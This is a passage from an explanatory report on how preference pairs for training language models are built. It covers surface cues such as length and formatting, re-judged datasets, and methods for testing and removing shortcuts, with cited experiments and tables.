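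These pairs were used to train a reward model for an editing system, not for a chat model. Before reinforcement learning, the editing system returned about 30% of answers unchanged despite clear criticism, and afterwards it stopped doing so. Its Arena-Hard score rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 64.4 to 62.8. In a small blind comparison with ordinary answers from the same underlying model, annotators rated 16 of the full system's answers better, 21 about the same and 7 worse. The full system also writes several drafts and picks the best result, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of editing.

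The companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains human comparisons of answers, with prompts and answers taken from the same collection. Three to five people compared the two answers to each prompt, on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. After removing comparisons on which annotators disagreed strongly, Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on the remaining 40,476 and did not use the edits.

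No published experiment appears to train the same model on both kinds of data and compare the results, or to compare the revision rule with blind human choices on a fixed set of drafts and revisions. HelpSteer3 would allow most of this. For prompts with an edited answer, a developer could train one model to prefer the edit to the original and another on people's choices between the two originals. The edit contains new human writing that the originals lack, so a third model should be trained on blind human comparisons of the edit with the original. The first and third models would then be trained on the same texts, so any consistent difference between them over several training runs would come from the labels.

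## Surface cues in synthetic preference pairs

When authorship determines the preference label, training rewards any feature that distinguishes the two authors. This includes surface cues, which are features that separate chosen from rejected texts without making the chosen ones better, such as frequent headings. Most of the evidence on surface cues comes from synthetic pairs, whose texts were written by models. These pairs are usually separate answers rather than a draft and its revision, and only some of the evidence applies to revisions.

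### Seven ways to build safety data

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs built in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts. All six had already gone through SFT on general and safety examples.

In three of the datasets, the model's own answer was always the rejected one. The preferred answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the answers people had chosen in the original dataset. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. The pool held the model's own answers, those of six models of similar size, or those of 11 models including GPT-4o. The remaining dataset was the original human-labelled one.

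The choice of dataset hardly changed the average score on five standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 63% with every dataset. Some scores on individual tests changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after training to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, compared with 47% after training on the original dataset, but a higher score on a test of truthfulness offset the drop.

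Safety results differed far more. The researchers sent each trained model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how often a reply got the most harmful grade.

| Training pairs | Average over six models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | 57% | 31%, 69% |
| Larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 33%, 69% |
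| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 30%, 66% |
| Six similar models' answers, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3%, 45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4%, 41% |
| Eleven models' answers, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4%, 39% |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1%, 29% |

All six models were safest when trained on their own ranked answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, and that mixing answers from different models encourages shortcuts. But the pool of answers from 11 models is also a mixture, and its average result is much closer to the best than to the worst. Like the best dataset, it used a reward model to compare answers, so the fixed label seems to account for more of the damage than the mixture does. A version of the GPT-4o dataset with labels from the reward model would have tested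 this. The researchers describe such a version but leave it out of their full table of safety results.

The top of the ranking also depends on the measure. On a cruder check that looks for stock refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models did at least as well as the model's own answers in all six cases. The three datasets with fixed labels still had the worst averages.

Surface cues may not be the only cause. After safety training, many of the models' own answers were probably refusals, and the fixed rule marked them all as rejected. Razin and colleagues found that training against good refusals can make a model less safe even when both texts in a pair have the same author.

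### Signs of a shortcut

When GPT-4o's answers were always the preferred ones, the training loss fell from about 0.69 to almost zero within a few steps, which means the models had quickly learned to rank nearly every pair correctly and by a wide margin. The loss fell slowly when the models were trained on their own ranked answers.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to tell chosen texts from rejected ones. Its scores for GPT-4o's answers and the model's own had almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when the model wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers.

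Neither observation proves that the models took a shortcut, because a large, real difference in safety would also be easy to learn. But the models fitted the labels very well and still answered harmful requests, which is reason to suspect one. Across all the models and datasets, safety was best when the two sides were moderately separable. Where the classifier could barely tell them apart, the labels may have had too little to do with safety.

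The researchers then tried removing likely cues one at a time. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected texts changed the failure rate from 51% to 49%. Keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%, and removing stray formatting gave 60%. With 100 test requests, none of these differs clearly from 51%. The tests were also limited because they used the human-chosen answers, while the evidence on loss and separability came from GPT-4o's. And length can still predict the winner in many individual pairs even when the averages match.

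Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) looked at formatting more closely in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset with answers from many models and labels from a judge, and replaced its answers with those of two models, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. This rule had worked well for Geng and colleagues, but here pairs from a 4-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model made half of the six trained models worse, while the original data improved all six. Yet during training, the models ranked the two-model pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original pairs.

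Length alone does not seem to explain the poor training results. The larger Qwen model wrote the longer answer 82% of the time, but in pairs from the OLMo 2 family, the larger model's answer was longer less than half the time, and training on those also went badly. Curci and colleagues gave a classifier 11 formatting features of answers to maths problems, such as bold type and hash marks, but not the prompt or the answer's length. Guessing would score a random chosen text above a random rejected one 50% of the time, while the classifier would do so 83% of the time for OLMo pairs and 100% of the time for pairs selected as extreme cases.

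They also derive how well a single feature predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen texts and $p_r$ of rejected ones, the best guess based on it alone is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

The proof assumes that the two texts are independent, but the result also holds for revisions. The guess is right when only the chosen text has the feature and wrong when only the rejected text does. The difference between the probabilities of these two cases is $p_c - p_r$, whether or not the texts are independent.

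For the reviser who raised British spelling from 20% to 40%, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 60%. This is true even if the reviser only ever changes American spelling to British, so that the British version wins every pair where the spelling differs. A cue with modest overall accuracy can therefore be perfect in the pairs where it differs, and this is more likely with revisions than with separate answers.

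### Re-judging the Orca pairs

Surface cues do most harm when the label is also wrong. Intel's Orca dataset shows how often labels can be wrong. It contains 12,859 pairs in which an answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo is always labelled better than one from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, checked this assumption by shuffling the two answers to each question and having GPT-4 Turbo rate both, as described in its *Clean an existing preference dataset*.

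| Verdict | Pairs (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT answer better | 6,900 | 53% |
| Tie | 4,000 | 31% |
| Llama answer better | 2,000 | 16% |

Argilla published rounded counts for the ties and reversals, and the top row counts the remaining pairs. The ties include pairs for which the judge returned no rating. The GPT answer won about 77% of the pairs that had a winner. The judge may have missed some reversals because it rated each pair only once and belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the chosen answers.

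In January 2024, dvilasuero (2024) announced the re-judged dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and recommended a filter that keeps 5,922 pairs, a cut of 54%. The filter drops ties, pairs whose winning answer scored below 8, and questions that closely match GSM8K's training set. The 54% is not an error rate, because the last two conditions removed about 2,900 pairs whether or not their labels were right, and reversed pairs can stay in with their labels swapped.

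A model trained on the filtered pairs outperformed the same model trained on all of them, according to Argilla. The improvement could have come from correcting labels, dropping ties or keeping only good answers, since the company did all three at once. In the comments on the announcement, a reader suggested having GPT-4 improve the answers, and dvilasuero sketched how to do it with the judge's critiques. Pairing each improved answer with its original would create revision pairs, but it would also add the untested assumption that the revised answer is better.

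### What a reviser leaves behind

A revision keeps some of the draft's wording, so surface cues can appear in fewer places than in a fresh answer, though all the new wording comes from the reviser.

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had language models improve student essays and short arguments, and measured the changes. Their strongest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, merged sentences much more often than it added or deleted them. It also used more words of four to six syllables and put more explanatory phrases after nouns. The larger models made the texts harder to read. A classifier could learn to detect these habits without learning to judge whether the argument had improved.

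Many such edits don't help. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* reports on a GPT copyeditor that made many changes for readability. Assessors judged about a quarter of them neutral and 14% harmful. Under the revision rule, the chosen texts would include all the changes.

Caveats can become cues in the same way. A reviser asked to make answers safer will tend to add warnings, as in the salmonella example. If it also adds them to answers to harmless questions, a model can learn that answers with warnings are preferred without learning when a warning is useful. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which stock phrases such as "I apologize" became markers of a preferred answer.

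Revisers may also prefer adding to cutting. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams et al., 2021) reports eight experiments in which people often missed improvements that involved taking something away. The tasks included editing text, according to a comment on the work, *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (Fischer, Winter et al., 2021). People missed more of these improvements when the instructions didn't remind them that they could subtract, when they had only one attempt, and when they were distracted. A paid editor working through a queue of drafts often works under all three conditions.

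Language models can be more biased toward adding than people are. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave people and GPT-4 two kinds of task, making a grid pattern symmetrical and editing the summary of a news article. People chose to add in 57% of cases and GPT-4 in 71%. GPT-4 lengthened the text more often when the summary task said "improve" instead of "edit". This matters for revision data because a request for a revision is usually a request for an improvement. The researchers excluded summaries whose word count hadn't changed, so the figures show the direction of changes in length, but not how often a reviser who was free to keep the same length would change it.

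Whether revision lengthens or shortens a text depends on the model and the text. *More is More* (2024) reports a bias towards addition in most of the models tested, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten summaries. The models that Huber and Niklaus tested shortened longer essays by 5% to 37% on average and lengthened very short arguments by about 40%. All of these models are now old, so a developer should measure how the current reviser changes length instead of assuming that it adds text.

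A mixture of long and short drafts could hide the problem. If a reviser shortens essays and lengthens brief replies, chosen and rejected texts may have the same average length overall, even though length predicts the label within each kind of task. Curci and colleagues show that their formula applies separately to each kind of prompt. A model can usually tell an essay question from a quick factual one, so it can learn to write shorter essays and longer factual answers.

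### Synthetic pairs that train well

Synthetic preference data can still produce better results than human data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks. The highest average afterwards, 61.0, came from UltraFeedback, whose answers and ratings all come from models. The best human-labelled dataset gave 58.1, and human votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the average to as low as 51.5, mostly because the model became much less safe.

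The unfiltered Orca pairs gave a score of only 57.2. There are fewer of them than UltraFeedback pairs, which may explain part of the gap, but a human-labelled dataset of 9,270 pairs reached 58.0. UltraFeedback draws its answers from many models and a judge labels them, so no one model always writes the preferred answer. Ivison and colleagues found that the quality of the preferences mattered more than the quality of the answers.

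Fixed labels sometimes work too, as they did for Geng and colleagues. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended that result to mathematical reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, without checking any answers. The 8-billion-parameter model improved about as much as it did when they trained it on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, with correct answers labelled chosen and wrong ones rejected. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made it worse.

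In another experiment, the same researchers built pairs from a single model's solutions, with every combination of right and wrong answers. The trained model's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and it rose even when every chosen answer was wrong and every rejected answer was right. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Whatever the reason, a small benchmark gain after training on revision pairs would be weak evidence that the revisions were better than their drafts.

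### Testing for cues

A developer can test revision pairs for surface cues with a classifier that isn't given the prompt. Without the prompt, the classifier can't determine whether an answer is relevant or follows instructions, so it has to rely on features of the text. For each pair, the developer subtracts one text's features from the other's, so that shared wording cancels out. The developer then trains the classifier on pairs from some drafts and tests how well it predicts the labels of pairs from others, keeping all revisions of the same draft in the same group. The developer should report accuracy separately for each kind of task, for the same reason that applies to length.

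A classifier given the full text might reach high accuracy by detecting real improvements, such as fewer spelling mistakes, so high accuracy doesn't prove there is a problem. The result is easier to interpret when the classifier is restricted to features that readers don't care about, as Curci and colleagues tried to do with formatting. Accuracy would also be low if the pairs were labelled at random, so a low score doesn't prove that the labels are good.

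The training run provides a warning that takes less work to obtain. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making preference pairs. In the first, a model wrote each chosen answer under instructions to be a good assistant and each rejected answer under instructions to be a bad one. In the second, called steering, the model had no such instructions, but the researchers pushed its internal state towards or away from qualities such as honesty as it wrote. The table shows how many pairs each trained model ranked correctly after 100 steps, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

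| Training | Pairs ranked correctly, Llama 3 | Win rate, Llama 3 | Pairs ranked correctly, Qwen2 | Win rate, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.6% | – | 10.0% |
| Opposing instructions | 98% | 5.9% | 97% | 9.8% |
| Steering | 68% | 16.1% | 71% | 17.2% |

The models learned to tell good from bad in these pairs almost immediately, but training on them helped very little. If a model reaches 98% accuracy on revision pairs this early, the pairs are worth checking for surface cues, although a model could also learn very clear corrections this quickly.

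### Removing cues

Controlling length is the simplest remedy and the easiest to overrate. It prevents one known shortcut, but the models in both *More is Less* and the OLMo experiments did badly even without a strong length cue. Developers who match lengths should do so within each kind of task. A strict limit can also exclude useful revisions, since some drafts are wrong because they are too short or too long.

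Another idea is to have one model rewrite both the draft and the revision in its own style. This would largely remove the reviser's spelling and sentence rhythm from the comparison. The rewriting model might also remove the improvement, for instance by correcting an error in the draft that the reviser had fixed, so someone would have to check that the intended difference was still there.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The *Index SLM Technical Report* reports a preference for the model's own refusals over human-written ones. In *G-Zero* (2026), one model answers each question with and without a hint, and the hinted answer is labelled as chosen. The method uses only pairs in which the hint makes a fairly small difference to the answer's probability. But the failure of the good-and-bad instructions shows that a single author isn't enough, because different instructions can leave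 cues as strong as different authors do.

Adding deliberately worsened revisions is meant to remove the correlation between the reviser and the label. The reviser improves half the drafts, and those revisions are chosen over the drafts. The same reviser adds a fault to each remaining draft, and the draft is chosen instead. If British spelling appears in 20% of drafts and 40% of each kind of revision, it appears in 30% of both chosen and rejected texts, so it no longer predicts the label.

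This works only if the reviser keeps the same writing style when it makes an answer worse. Chen and colleagues warn that a model told to be unhelpful may become curt or negative, which creates a new cue. Asking for one specific error, such as a wrong cooking time, should be safer than asking for a bad answer. When they used steering, they steered the rejected answers only slightly, because a huge gap in quality makes the pair trivial to rank. Even knowing for certain which answer is worse may not be enough, since plain DPO gave erratic results on Fodeh and colleagues' damaged records.

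A developer can also filter pairs by the reason for the preference. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, begin with a criterion, such as citing primary sources. One judge scores how well each answer meets it, and another scores overall quality without knowing the criterion. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap between two answers on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality, they compute

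$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

and drop pairs below 0.6. They also require the chosen answer to score higher with both judges. With 20,000 pairs selected this way, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.6 on AlpacaEval, against 66.5 with 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. On a creative writing test the scores were 74.5 and 59.0. These are single training runs, and the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels.

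The method suits revisions because the reviser's instructions already supply the criterion. Suppose a reviser is asked to make an answer safer, and the revision raises safety by 2 points and overall quality by 5. The ratio of safety gain to quality gain is 0.4. Most of the gain must have come from something else, so the filter drops the pair. The filter could discard good revisions that fixed several faults at once. It would also miss a habit that doesn't affect the judges' scores, such as British spelling. A pair with a real improvement in safety would pass the filter and still contain the spelling cue.

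Using several revisers makes habits that no judge would notice a weaker cue, provided the revisers don't share them. Curci and colleagues tested the equivalent for separately written answers. They drew the answers from nine models and used the models' benchmark results to choose the preferred answer in each pair. One of the four models they trained gained 2.0 points on this data, compared with 0.8 on the average two-model dataset, and another gained 1.5 compared with 0.6. A third did slightly better with nine models than with two, and the fourth didn't. All four still gained much more from training on the original data, where a judge had compared the answers.
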